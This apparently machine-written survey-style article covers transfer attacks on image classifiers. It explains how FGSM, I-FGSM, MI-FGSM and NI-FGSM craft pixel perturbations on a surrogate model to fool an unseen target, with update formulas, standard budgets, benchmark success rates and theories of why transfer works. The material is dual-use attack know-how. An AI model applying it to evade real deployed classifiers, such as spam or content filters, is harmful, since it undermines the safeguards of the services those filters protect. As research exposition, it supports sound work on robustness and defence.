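# Transfer attacks on image classifiers: fooling an unseen model with images made on a surrogate

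## What a transfer attack is and how its success is counted

A transfer attack is a way to make an image classifier give wrong answers without access to its internal workings. The attacker makes small changes, together called the *perturbation*, to the pixels of a photograph until a classifier they do have access to, the *surrogate*, mislabels it. They then show the altered photograph to the classifier they want to fool, the *target*, which quite often mislabels it too.

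Transfer attacks are a practical worry because they make secrecy a weak defence. If a company keeps its classifier private, outsiders cannot use it to compute which pixels to change, but an attacker with a surrogate may not need to. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a spammer who alters an image file so that a social network's spam detector misclassifies it.

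### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to a label. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), which makes 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. A neural network turns these into one raw score, or logit, for each possible class, and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The label it outputs is the class with the highest probability. ImageNet, the photograph collection that most of this research uses, has 1,000 classes.

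The loss measures how badly the network does on one image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. A network that puts 90% on the correct label has a loss of about 0.1, and one that puts 1% there has a loss of about 4.6. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image's pixels to raise the loss.

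To know whether to raise or lower each of the image's 150,528 pixel values, the attacker needs the input gradient, a list with one entry per value. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly, so the attacker raises values with positive entries and lowers those with negative ones. One backward pass through a network computes the whole list but requires the network's weights, so an attacker who doesn't have the target's weights needs a surrogate.

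### What the attacker knows

Kurakin and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute its gradient directly. In a black-box attack with probing, the attacker can send images to the model and see its outputs. In a black-box attack without probing, the attacker can't send the model any images until the altered image is finished.

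Probing attacks search for a damaging perturbation by testing images on the target, and each test uses a query. Some use the logits the target returns, and others use only the label. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, calls these score-based and decision-based attacks. A transfer attack in its strict form uses no queries. Some attacks combine the two approaches. For example, an attacker can send images to the target, train a surrogate using the target's answers as labels, and then attack by transfer.

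An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose beforehand, which is much harder to achieve.

### Two ways to spend the budget

Without some limit on the perturbation the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat. The usual limit is a budget ε, the most that any single pixel value may move. Write $f_s$ for the surrogate, $x$ for the original image, $y$ for its correct label and $L$ for the loss. The attacker then wants

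$$x^{adv} = \arg\max_{x'} L(f_s(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

where the double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any one value. The target appears nowhere in this formula. The attacker solves a problem about the surrogate and hopes that the solution also works on the target, $f_t$, so that $f_t(x^{adv}) \neq y$.

The quickest approximate solution is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

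$$x^{adv} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_s(x), y))$$

FGSM treats the loss as a linear function of the pixel values. A linear loss increases most when each pixel value moves as far as the budget allows in the direction that raises the loss, however little that value affects the loss. FGSM therefore uses only the signs of the gradient's entries.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a short calculation to explain why such small changes can matter. They consider a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, a perturbation that matches the sign of every weight shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. With 150,528 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, an average weight of 0.001 and a budget $\epsilon$ of 16/255, the shift is about 9.4, which is large for a logit. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

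Real networks are not straight slopes, though, and the gradient changes as the image moves. The iterative version, I-FGSM, therefore takes $T$ small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t), y))\}$$

The clip keeps each pixel value within ε of its original value. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the chosen label and subtracts the step to lower the loss for that label.

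The standard settings are a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. If a red value starts at 120 and its gradient entry is positive, FGSM moves it straight to 136. I-FGSM moves it to 121.6, then recomputes the gradient before the next step. If the entry stays positive for all ten steps, the value also ends at 136. If the entry is positive for seven steps and negative for three, the value ends four steps up, at 126.4, which becomes 126 when saved as an ordinary image file. Clipping to the budget never changes a value at these settings, because ten steps of 1.6 add up to exactly 16. FGSM moves practically every value to the edge of the budget, while I-FGSM leaves many of them inside it.

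### How researchers noticed transfer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues first reported transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that gave adversarial examples their name. They used an optimiser to search for the smallest perturbation that would fool a network. In one experiment, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks with different architectures on one half, and a third network with the same architecture as the first on the other half. They then altered test digits until the first network got every one wrong. The second network mislabelled 26.2% of the altered digits, and the third mislabelled 5.9%.

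The 5.9% error rate is only a few points above the same network's 2.1% on unaltered digits. But when Szegedy and colleagues increased the average perturbation from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the two rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that size left both networks' error rates below 3%. So the effect was real, and it was not specific to one network or one set of training images.

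Goodfellow and colleagues also found that models often agree on the wrong answer. When a simple one-layer classifier and a deep network both mislabelled the same altered digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) looked beyond neural networks in *Transferability in Machine Learning*. Digits that they altered to fool a logistic regression also fooled a decision tree in 87.42% of cases, though the two kinds of model have little in common. Deep networks were the hardest to fool, with rates between 0.82% and 38.27% depending on the surrogate. Papernot and colleagues also trained surrogates for classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries per service. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of the resulting altered images, and Google's mislabelled 88.94%.

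### The common ImageNet test

Most later work uses small variations of one test, whose images come from the 2017 contest that Kurakin and colleagues describe. The organisers wanted photographs that no contestant's model could have been trained on, so they collected new ones, labelled them with an existing ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 of these images for development. Because every label started as a classifier's prediction, the set is probably a little easier than ImageNet.

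Wang and colleagues shrink the 1,000 images to 224 by 224 pixels and alter each one using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which builds up an image's content from small local filters. The budget is 16/255, with ten steps of 1.6/255 for untargeted attacks and 300 steps for targeted ones. They then test the altered images on seven other standard models. VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 are also convolutional networks, while ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin are vision transformers, a newer family that relates patches from all over the image to one another.

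The last five models on the list are defended. AT is a network trained on altered images to resist them. RS, or randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of the image and returns the most common label. HGD, NRP and DiffPure try to remove the perturbation from the image before classifying it.

The score is the success rate. For a set $A$ of altered images,

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{x_i^{adv} \in A} \mathbb{1}\left(f_t(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right)$$

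where the 1 in front of the bracket equals one if the target's label is wrong and zero otherwise. In words, it is the share of altered images that the target mislabels.

This formula counts a mislabeled image as a success even if the target also mislabeled the original. If a model mislabels 20% of the original images, an attack that changes nothing scores 20%. This seems to matter a lot for the AT model, which mislabels 40.0% of images under FGSM, 39.7% under I-FGSM, and not much more under nearly all the much stronger attacks in the review. The most likely explanation is that it would have mislabeled most of those images anyway.

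*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) starts only from images that every model in the experiment classifies correctly, so errors the target already made on the original images can't count as successes. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines a "fooling rate" $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of altered images that fool the surrogate and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the target. This is the right measure for an attacker who sends the target only images that have already fooled the surrogate.

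The choice of which images to count can change which attack looks stronger. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) made adversarial images on one copy of the Inception-v3 network and tested them on another copy trained from different random starting weights. Over all the images, FGSM produced 52% errors and the iterative method 51%. When they counted only images that the surrogate had classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, FGSM produced 56% errors and the iterative method 46%.

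### Better on the surrogate, worse elsewhere

I-FGSM ought to be the better attack. It follows the loss as it bends, where FGSM makes one leap on a single reading of the slope. On the surrogate it is far better. These are the success rates that Wang and colleagues report for the two methods, in per cent:

| Model | Role | FGSM | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | surrogate | 49.2 | 99.6 |
| VGG-16 | convolutional target | 54.6 | 36.5 |
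| MobileNet-v2 | convolutional target | 48.2 | 33.6 |
| Inception-v3 | convolutional target | 32.8 | 17.7 |
| ViT | transformer target | 11.9 | 7.5 |
| PiT | transformer target | 14.1 | 11.7 |
| Visformer | transformer target | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Swin | transformer target | 19.4 | 15.7 |
| AT | defended target | 40.0 | 39.7 |
| HGD | defended target | 8.8 | 5.9 |
| RS | defended target | 26.8 | 26.2 |
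| NRP | defended target | 53.1 | 42.3 |
| DiffPure | defended target | 15.8 | 8.7 |

I-FGSM fools its surrogate, ResNet-50, almost every time but does worse than FGSM on all twelve other models. The gap is 18 points on VGG-16 and almost zero on AT and RS. FGSM has a higher success rate on VGG-16 than on its own surrogate. The 7.5% for ViT, a pure transformer, includes images that ViT misclassifies without the perturbation, so the perturbation accounts for less than 7.5%.

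Dong and colleagues found the same pattern on older networks using only images that all their models classified correctly, so the way of counting does not explain it. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, going from FGSM to I-FGSM raised success on the surrogate from 72.3% to 100% but lowered it on a 152-layer ResNet from 25.3% to 16.2%. However, images made on two surrogates related to Inception-v3 fooled it slightly more often with I-FGSM than with FGSM (35.8% against 32.7%, and 37.8% against 32.6%), so the order can reverse when the target is similar enough to the surrogate.

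Kurakin and colleagues suggested in 2016 that iterative methods overfit to the surrogate's particular weights. Dong and colleagues also describe this as overfitting, and say that FGSM "underfits" because the loss isn't linear over a step of 16 levels. When they increased the number of steps from one to ten with the budget fixed, I-FGSM's success on the other networks fell gradually. They then added momentum, a running total of past gradients, to keep the strength that comes from many steps without tying the altered image so closely to one network. Many later attacks build on this method.

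## Theory of why perturbations transfer

Describing I-FGSM's failure on other models as overfitting does not explain why a perturbation computed on one network can fool a different one at all. Researchers have proposed explanations based on the two models' gradients, their shared training data, and the shape of the surrogate's loss around the altered image. These explanations overlap more than they compete, and most of the mathematics is exact only for models far simpler than an ImageNet classifier.

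### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, treat the target's loss as a straight slope near the original image. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, and $g_s$ and $g_t$ for the loss gradients of the surrogate and the target at that image. Then

$$L(f_t(x+\delta), y) \approx L(f_t(x), y) + \delta \cdot g_t$$

The attacker doesn't know $g_t$ and has to fit $\delta$ to $g_s$ instead. The algebra is cleanest if the budget ε limits the perturbation's length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) rather than the largest change to any one value. The best perturbation against the surrogate is then $\epsilon g_s / \|g_s\|_2$, and putting it into the formula gives the rise in the target's loss:

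$$\Delta L_t \approx \epsilon \, \|g_t\|_2 \cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|_2 \, \|g_t\|_2}$$

An attacker with full access to the target could raise its loss by at most $\epsilon \|g_t\|_2$. A transfer attack therefore achieves a fraction of that maximum equal to the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients, which is called gradient alignment.

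A small example shows the same thing with the usual per-pixel budget. Suppose an image has four values, and each model's score for the correct class is a weighted sum of them. The surrogate's weights are (3, −1, 2, −2) and the target's are (2, −2, 1, 1). With a budget of 0.1, the attacker subtracts 0.1 times the sign of each surrogate weight, which changes the values by −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. The surrogate's score falls by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 2 + 2) = 0.8. The target's score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 2 + 1 − 1) = 0.4, compared with 0.1 × (2 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 0.6 for a direct attack. The transfer attack achieves two thirds of the maximum because the weights' signs agree on three values, while the change to the fourth raises the target's score.

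According to the formula, a target with a larger gradient is also easier to fool, but gradient sizes are awkward to compare between models. Doubling all the target's weights in the example would double the fall in score to 0.8, but it would also double the starting score, so the label would flip at the same budget. Demontis and colleagues compare gradient sizes only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. In their tests, the classifier with the largest gradients was not the easiest to fool.

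They add a third factor that the formula leaves out, the variability of the surrogate's loss. The surrogate's loss surface depends partly on which images it was trained on. To measure this, they train the surrogate on several training sets drawn from the same source and take the variance of its loss at the attacked point. If the variance is high, the attack may have reached a peak in the loss that exists for only one training set, and there is little reason to expect the target to share it.

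Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten 8s and 9s, with separate sets of 5,900 digits for surrogate and target, and on Android malware. They trained a smoother, strongly regularised version and a more complex version of each type of model. The smoother versions were better surrogates on average, even with a fifth of the training data, and were also harder to fool directly. Better alignment between surrogate and target was associated with a higher error rate relative to a direct attack. Targets without gradients were also vulnerable. For example, one decision tree had a rule that depended on whether a pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

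The largest network in the digit tests had two hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the tests are only indirect evidence about large image models. The assumption that the loss changes linearly is also doubtful for those models, since Dong and colleagues attributed FGSM's weakness to the loss not being linear over 16 pixel levels.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

If only one exact direction fooled each model, two models would rarely share it. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, tried to count the directions that work. They looked for perturbations of length ε, all at right angles to one another, that each raise the loss by at least some amount γ. Under the straight-slope approximation, the largest possible number is

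$$k = \min\left\{\left\lfloor \left(\frac{\epsilon \|g\|_2}{\gamma}\right)^2 \right\rfloor, d\right\}$$

where $d$ is the number of input values and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The reason is close to Pythagoras's theorem: the squared parts of the gradient along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than its squared length, and every useful direction takes up at least $(\gamma/\epsilon)^2$ of it. If a full step along the gradient raises the loss 6.7 times as much as necessary, there is room for 44 directions.

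On MNIST digits, with two fully connected networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44.28 directions that fooled the surrogate, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the surrogate's directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer directions, with 15.18 fooling the surrogate and 2.24 of those also fooling the target. The perturbations were large. A length of 5, spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, would change each pixel by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly three times the 16/255 of the ImageNet test.

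Tramèr and colleagues left the per-pixel version of the count as an open problem, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gave a construction for it. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) instead studies the size of the space by restricting a direct attack to a randomly chosen subspace. When the budget ε limits the perturbation's length, success depends almost entirely on ε times the square root of the fraction of dimensions the attacker may use, so an attacker with a quarter of the dimensions needs about twice the budget. The rule follows from a linear model but held closely for real image classifiers, which suggests that they are roughly linear over short distances.

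Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted label changes. For a pair of neural networks, moving a digit in the adversarial direction crossed the surrogate's boundary after an average distance of 1.64, and the target's boundary lay 0.32 nearer or further. With an adversarially trained target, the gap grew to 0.63, well within a perturbation budget of 5. An attack that modestly overshoots the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's as well.

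Some of this closeness comes from the data. In a task of telling 3s from 7s, Tramèr and colleagues shifted every digit along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, without using a surrogate. A linear model's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39%, a fully connected network's from 99.3% to 43%, and a convolutional network's from 99.9% to 76%. They proved that the shift fools a model with non-zero probability if the model's final weights point roughly along the difference between the class averages and its internal features preserve the direction of the shift. The convolutional network's features did not preserve that direction, and it was the hardest to fool.

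They then built a case in which transfer fails. They gave two central pixels opposite signs in every image of a 3 and matching signs in every image of a 7. A linear model can't use this difference because neither pixel alone indicates the digit, but a quadratic model can multiply the two pixels and identify the digit from the sign of the product. Small perturbations still fooled both models, but perturbations made on one no longer worked on the other. Before the change, more than 60% had transferred. So two accurate models that are both easy to fool don't have to share weaknesses if they rely on different features of the same images.

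### Features that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues build an account of transfer on such clues in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They define a feature as any function $f$ from an image to a number. For a two-class problem with labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst perturbation within the budget:

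$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \, y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but a small perturbation can reverse its correlation with that label. Ordinary training rewards any predictive feature, so networks learn non-robust ones too. If these features are properties of the data, two networks trained on similar data will probably both learn them, and a perturbation that reverses them in one network will reverse them in the other.

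In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used the training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They perturbed each image until a standard network gave it some other label, $t$, and then relabelled it as $t$. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat". When the researchers chose $t$ at random, a new network trained only on these apparently wrong labels scored 63.3% on ordinary, correctly labelled test images. Guessing would score 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%.

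When the new labels were random, the perturbation might have leaked a little robust information about the class $t$ into the images. Leakage is a less plausible explanation for the result of a second version, in which a fixed rule determined the new label from the old one. The network trained on those images still scored 43.7% on the test, although their visible features were paired with the wrong class and a network that learned from those features would have done badly.

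To connect this with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's perturbations. A correlation across only five architectures is weak evidence, but it fits the theory. They also cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that don't transfer and found that a network can't learn a good classifier from them. This supports the link between transfer and features, and shows that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network.

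Researchers disagree about how far these features belong to the data. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones, so the two are less distinct than their definitions suggest. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) goes further by testing the features under self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels. Robust features remained nearly as useful there as natural images, while non-robust features were hardly usable. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. Shared data is apparently not enough for transfer, and the surrogate and target may also need similar training. Most transfer experiments meet that condition because nearly all the models are supervised classifiers.

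### What smoothness adds

Gradient alignment at the original image can mislead if the gradients swing round a short distance away. Two decision boundaries can lie almost on top of each other while the gradients on either side are perpendicular nearly everywhere. Yang and colleagues deal with this in *TRS* (2021), which proves bounds on the probability that a targeted attack transfers. For a surrogate and a target with gradients no longer than $B$, the upper bound is

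$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_s + \xi_t}{\ell_{min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_s$ and $\xi_t$ are the models' average losses on ordinary images, and $\ell_{min}$ is the lowest loss that either model has for the attacker's chosen label on any original image. The constant $c$ is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients over all images and labels. The constant β is the fastest rate at which either gradient changes as the image changes, so a smaller β means a smoother model. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, which is the best alignment a single perturbation can have with both at once.

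As an invented example, suppose $\ell_{min}$ is 8, $\epsilon B$ is 2 and each average loss is 0.2. If $\beta\epsilon^2$ is 3, the limit is 40% for parallel gradients and 25% for perpendicular ones. If the models are smoother and $\beta\epsilon^2$ is 0.5, the limits are 11% and 10%. In this example, making the models smoother lowers the limit much more than making their gradients perpendicular.

The lower bound has the form $C - k\sqrt{1 - c_{min}}$, where $c_{min}$ is the lowest cosine between the two models' gradients, and $C$ and $k$ depend on error rates, the perturbation budget and smoothness. The bound rises as the gradients become more aligned, and it is closer to the upper bound when the models are smoother. This fits Demontis and colleagues' finding that smooth models make good surrogates. In a smooth model, the gradient at the original image still approximates how the loss changes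 throughout the budget, so transfer depends on how well the gradients align.

Both bounds use worst cases over every possible image, which nobody can measure for a large network, and the upper bound applies only to budgets small enough to keep the denominator positive. The supporting experiments are also indirect. Yang and colleagues trained groups of models on CIFAR-10 and attacked each group directly with a budget of 0.01. Under a 50-step attack, a group trained only to have perpendicular gradients kept 0.0% accuracy, while a group also trained for smoothness kept 50.5%.

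### Interactions inside the perturbation

In the four-value example, the effects of the four changes simply add up. In a real network, a change in one region of the image may work only if another region changes too. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, argue that perturbations which depend heavily on such teamwork transfer badly. They borrow their measure from game theory. Let $v(S)$ be the success of the attack on the surrogate when only the regions in a set $S$ are perturbed, measured by how far the best wrong class outscores the correct one. The interaction between regions $i$ and $j$ is

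$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_S\big[v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S)\big]$$

which is the extra effect of perturbing both together, averaged over sets of other regions. It is zero if the effects add up.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, relate these interactions to the curvature of the surrogate's loss. They measure success by the rise in that loss and approximate the loss by a quadratic. The interactions, plus a matching term for each region on its own, then sum to $\delta^\top H \delta$, the curvature of the loss along the perturbation $\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

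Their analysis also gives a mechanism for I-FGSM's overfitting. Along a direction with curvature λ, a single step of size $b$ multiplies the gradient by $b$, while many tiny steps of the same total size multiply it by $(e^{b\lambda}-1)/\lambda$. With $b = 1$, the factor for many steps is 1 in the limit λ = 0 and about 3.2 at λ = 2. An iterative attack therefore puts much more of its perturbation into directions in which the surrogate's loss curves upwards, which gives it larger interactions than a single-step attack.

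The step from interactions to transfer is weaker. Zhang and colleagues call the mathematical analysis of transfer "ill-defined", because it depends on a difference between two models that isn't known in advance. They assume that networks recognise a class by similar features but usually differ in which class they rank second. A perturbation with large interactions pushes the image towards the surrogate's second-ranked class, which doesn't help transfer if the target ranks a different class second. This explanation seems plausible with 1,000 ImageNet classes, but it fits less well with the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, where the two models mostly gave the same wrong answer.

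Some of the evidence is a correlation across ResNet and DenseNet networks, where perturbations with larger interactions transferred less. Wang, Ren and colleagues also tested the link by adding a penalty on interactions to the attack. With perturbations limited to 16/255, success from DenseNet-201 to Inception-v4 rose from 37.6% to 63.0%, and most other pairs gained more than ten percentage points. Zhang and colleagues then proved that twelve existing methods, including momentum, reduce interactions. Their proofs cover simplified versions of the attacks, without the sign and clip operations, and assume that the perturbation barely changes which of the network's units are active. Total interaction is a form of curvature, so the penalty might work by finding flatter parts of the loss surface, and its gains don't show whether interactions between regions matter in themselves.

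### The surrogate as a training set

Many researchers explain flatness by an analogy with generalisation, the ability of a trained network to handle images it hasn't seen. Training fits a network's weights to a set of images, and the weights must then work on new images. A transfer attack fits an image to a surrogate, and the image must then fool an unseen target. The surrogate corresponds to the training set and the target to the test set, so I-FGSM's overfitting to its surrogate is like a network memorising its training images.

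The analogy suggests remedies, such as attacking several surrogates at once, much like collecting more data. But statistical guarantees about generalisation rely on thousands of training examples from the same source as the test examples, whereas an attacker often has one surrogate and the target isn't chosen at random.

Researchers have linked flat minima of the training loss to better generalisation, though that link is uncertain. The counterpart in transfer attacks is a flat maximum, an altered image at which the surrogate's loss stays high when the image changes slightly. If the target's loss surface is the surrogate's shifted sideways by a distance $d$, and the surrogate's loss peaks at height $h$ with curvature $c$, then the target's loss at that point is about $h - \frac{1}{2}cd^2$. When $d$ is 2, a sharp peak with a height of 10 and a curvature of 4 gives a target loss of 2, while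 a flat peak with a height of 5 and a curvature of 0.5 gives 4. When $d$ is 1, the sharp peak gives 8 and the flat one gives 4.75. Flatness therefore helps only if the models differ enough and the flat peak isn't too much lower than the sharp one.

The direct evidence that flatness helps transfer is mostly correlational. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024) compared nine attacks and found a very strong rank correlation between flatness and transfer. The spread of the loss values around the altered image predicted transfer better than the slope of the loss did. But the nine attacks differ in many ways besides flatness, so something else could explain why the flatter ones transfer better. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), which introduced an algorithm that seeks flat maxima, acknowledges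 that the theoretical link to transfer is missing.

Later theory links flatness to transfer under certain conditions. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves that a flat optimum improves transfer if the attacker also controls the shift between surrogates and target, which is $d$ in the sketch above. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) stresses the height of the loss instead, and calls it a significant challenge to gain flatness while keeping the loss high enough for a strong attack. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, describe the published results on flatness as conflicting. The safest reading is that flatness helps when surrogate and target differ moderately, but can't make up for a surrogate with the wrong features.

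### Large budgets and weak defences

Djilani and colleagues criticise the evidence for ten theories of transfer, including gradient similarity, shared subspaces, non-robust features and interactions. They object that researchers demonstrated these theories mostly with simple attacks, very large perturbation budgets and targets without serious defences. They prefer a budget of 4/255, a quarter of the usual one, and up-to-date robust models as targets.

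The complaint about budgets is fair for the digit experiments of Tramèr and colleagues and for the 16/255 budget used by Wang, Ren and colleagues. The complaint about undefended targets is slightly overstated, because by Djilani and colleagues' own count, five of the ten theories had some test against an adversarially trained model. In three of those five, though, the adversarial training used only FGSM images, an early and weak form of the defence.

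The theories are consistent with poor transfer to robust models, which Djilani and colleagues later measured. Demontis and colleagues' formula implies it when the target's gradients are small and point in a different direction from the surrogate's. On Ilyas and colleagues' account, a robust model has learned to ignore the features that an ordinary surrogate's perturbations reverse. Identifying which property matters most is harder, because gradient size, alignment, shared features and curvature all tend to change together when a model becomes robust, and tests on undefended models can't separate their effects.

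## Experiments on the update rule

I-FGSM computes a gradient at every step, uses its sign once and then discards it. The attacks in this section keep the same surrogate and starting image, and change only which gradients each step uses and how it combines them.

### Momentum

The simplest change is to remember. MI-FGSM, the attack that Dong and colleagues introduced, keeps a running total $g_t$ of past gradients, which starts at zero, and steps along the sign of that total:

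$$g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t), y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(g_{t+1})$$

At each step the attack does four things:

1. It computes the surrogate's loss gradient at the current image.
2. It divides that gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all its entries.
3. It multiplies the old total by the decay factor μ and adds the new gradient.
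4. It moves every pixel value by α in the direction given by the sign of the total.

Dong and colleagues divide each gradient by its norm because its size varies between steps. With cross-entropy, the gradient is tiny while the surrogate assigns high probability to the correct label, and it grows as the attack starts to work. Without the division, the last few gradients would far outweigh the early ones.

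Suppose the normalised gradients for one pixel value are +0.5, −0.4 and +0.5 over three steps. Real entries are far smaller, because the absolute values of all 150,528 sum to 1, but only their relative sizes matter here. With a decay factor of 1, the running total is 0.5, then 0.1, then 0.6. It stays positive, so a pixel value that starts at 120 rises by 1.6 at each step and reaches 124.8. I-FGSM would move the value up, down and up again, ending at 121.6. With a decay factor of 0.5, the running totals would be 0.5, −0.15 and 0.425, so the value would also fall at the second step.

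With a decay factor of 0, MI-FGSM is the same as I-FGSM. With a factor well above 1, the first gradient outweighs all the later ones, and the result approaches FGSM. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 with images made on Inception-v3, and success on other networks peaked at around 1. At a factor of 1, the accumulated gradient is a plain sum of every gradient so far.

Adding momentum to I-FGSM requires no extra gradient computations, and it roughly doubled the success rate on other networks in the original tests. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the success rate on Inception-v4 was 28.2% for FGSM, 22.8% for I-FGSM and 48.8% for MI-FGSM (I-FGSM with momentum). Success on the surrogate stayed at 100%. Against three adversarially trained networks, MI-FGSM's success rate was only 7.8% to 15.2%.

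Dong and colleagues offer two explanations. Momentum makes successive steps point in more similar directions, which may carry the image past small regions where only the surrogate makes a mistake. Steadier steps also cancel each other out less, so the final perturbation is larger, as in the pixel example. Size can't fully explain the difference, because FGSM moves practically every pixel value to the edge of the budget and still transfers much worse than MI-FGSM.

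### The NIPS 2017 competition

Dong and colleagues entered MI-FGSM in the 2017 contest at NIPS, a machine-learning conference, and won both the untargeted and targeted attack tracks. The organisers scored attacks on 5,000 images with budgets between 4/255 and 16/255, and ran every altered image through every submitted defence. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* cites both wins and notes that MI-FGSM keeps its success rate as the number of steps grows.

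The untargeted entry attacked eight networks at once, four of them adversarially trained, and the targeted entry attacked two or five depending on the budget, so the win doesn't measure what momentum alone contributed. Dong and colleagues isolated momentum in a separate test, attacking three networks together and using a fourth as the target. When the target was a 152-layer ResNet, I-FGSM succeeded on 43.5% of images and MI-FGSM on 69.6%, so momentum still helped a lot when the attack already had several surrogates.

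### Looking ahead

MI-FGSM corresponds to what optimisation researchers call heavy-ball momentum, as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes. Yurii Nesterov's 1983 refinement first jumps to where the accumulated momentum is about to carry the solution, and computes the gradient there. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, built this into an attack, NI-FGSM, in a paper that also introduced attacks on scaled copies of the image. The only change to MI-FGSM is the point at which the attack takes the gradient:

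$$x_t^{nes} = x_t + \alpha \mu \, g_t, \qquad g_{t+1} = \mu \, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t^{nes}), y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f_s(x_t^{nes}), y)\|_1}$$

NI-FGSM replaces one gradient with another, so it needs no extra gradients either.

Under this formula, the absolute entries of $g_t$ add up to at most 9 by the last of ten steps, spread over 150,528 values, so the look-ahead jump changes each pixel value by less than a thousandth of a level on average. The jump can matter only if the code rescales $g_t$, for example by dividing each gradient by the average of its absolute entries instead of their sum. That rescaling doesn't affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the signs of $g_t$. NI-FGSM's results do differ from MI-FGSM's, so the implementations presumably rescale.

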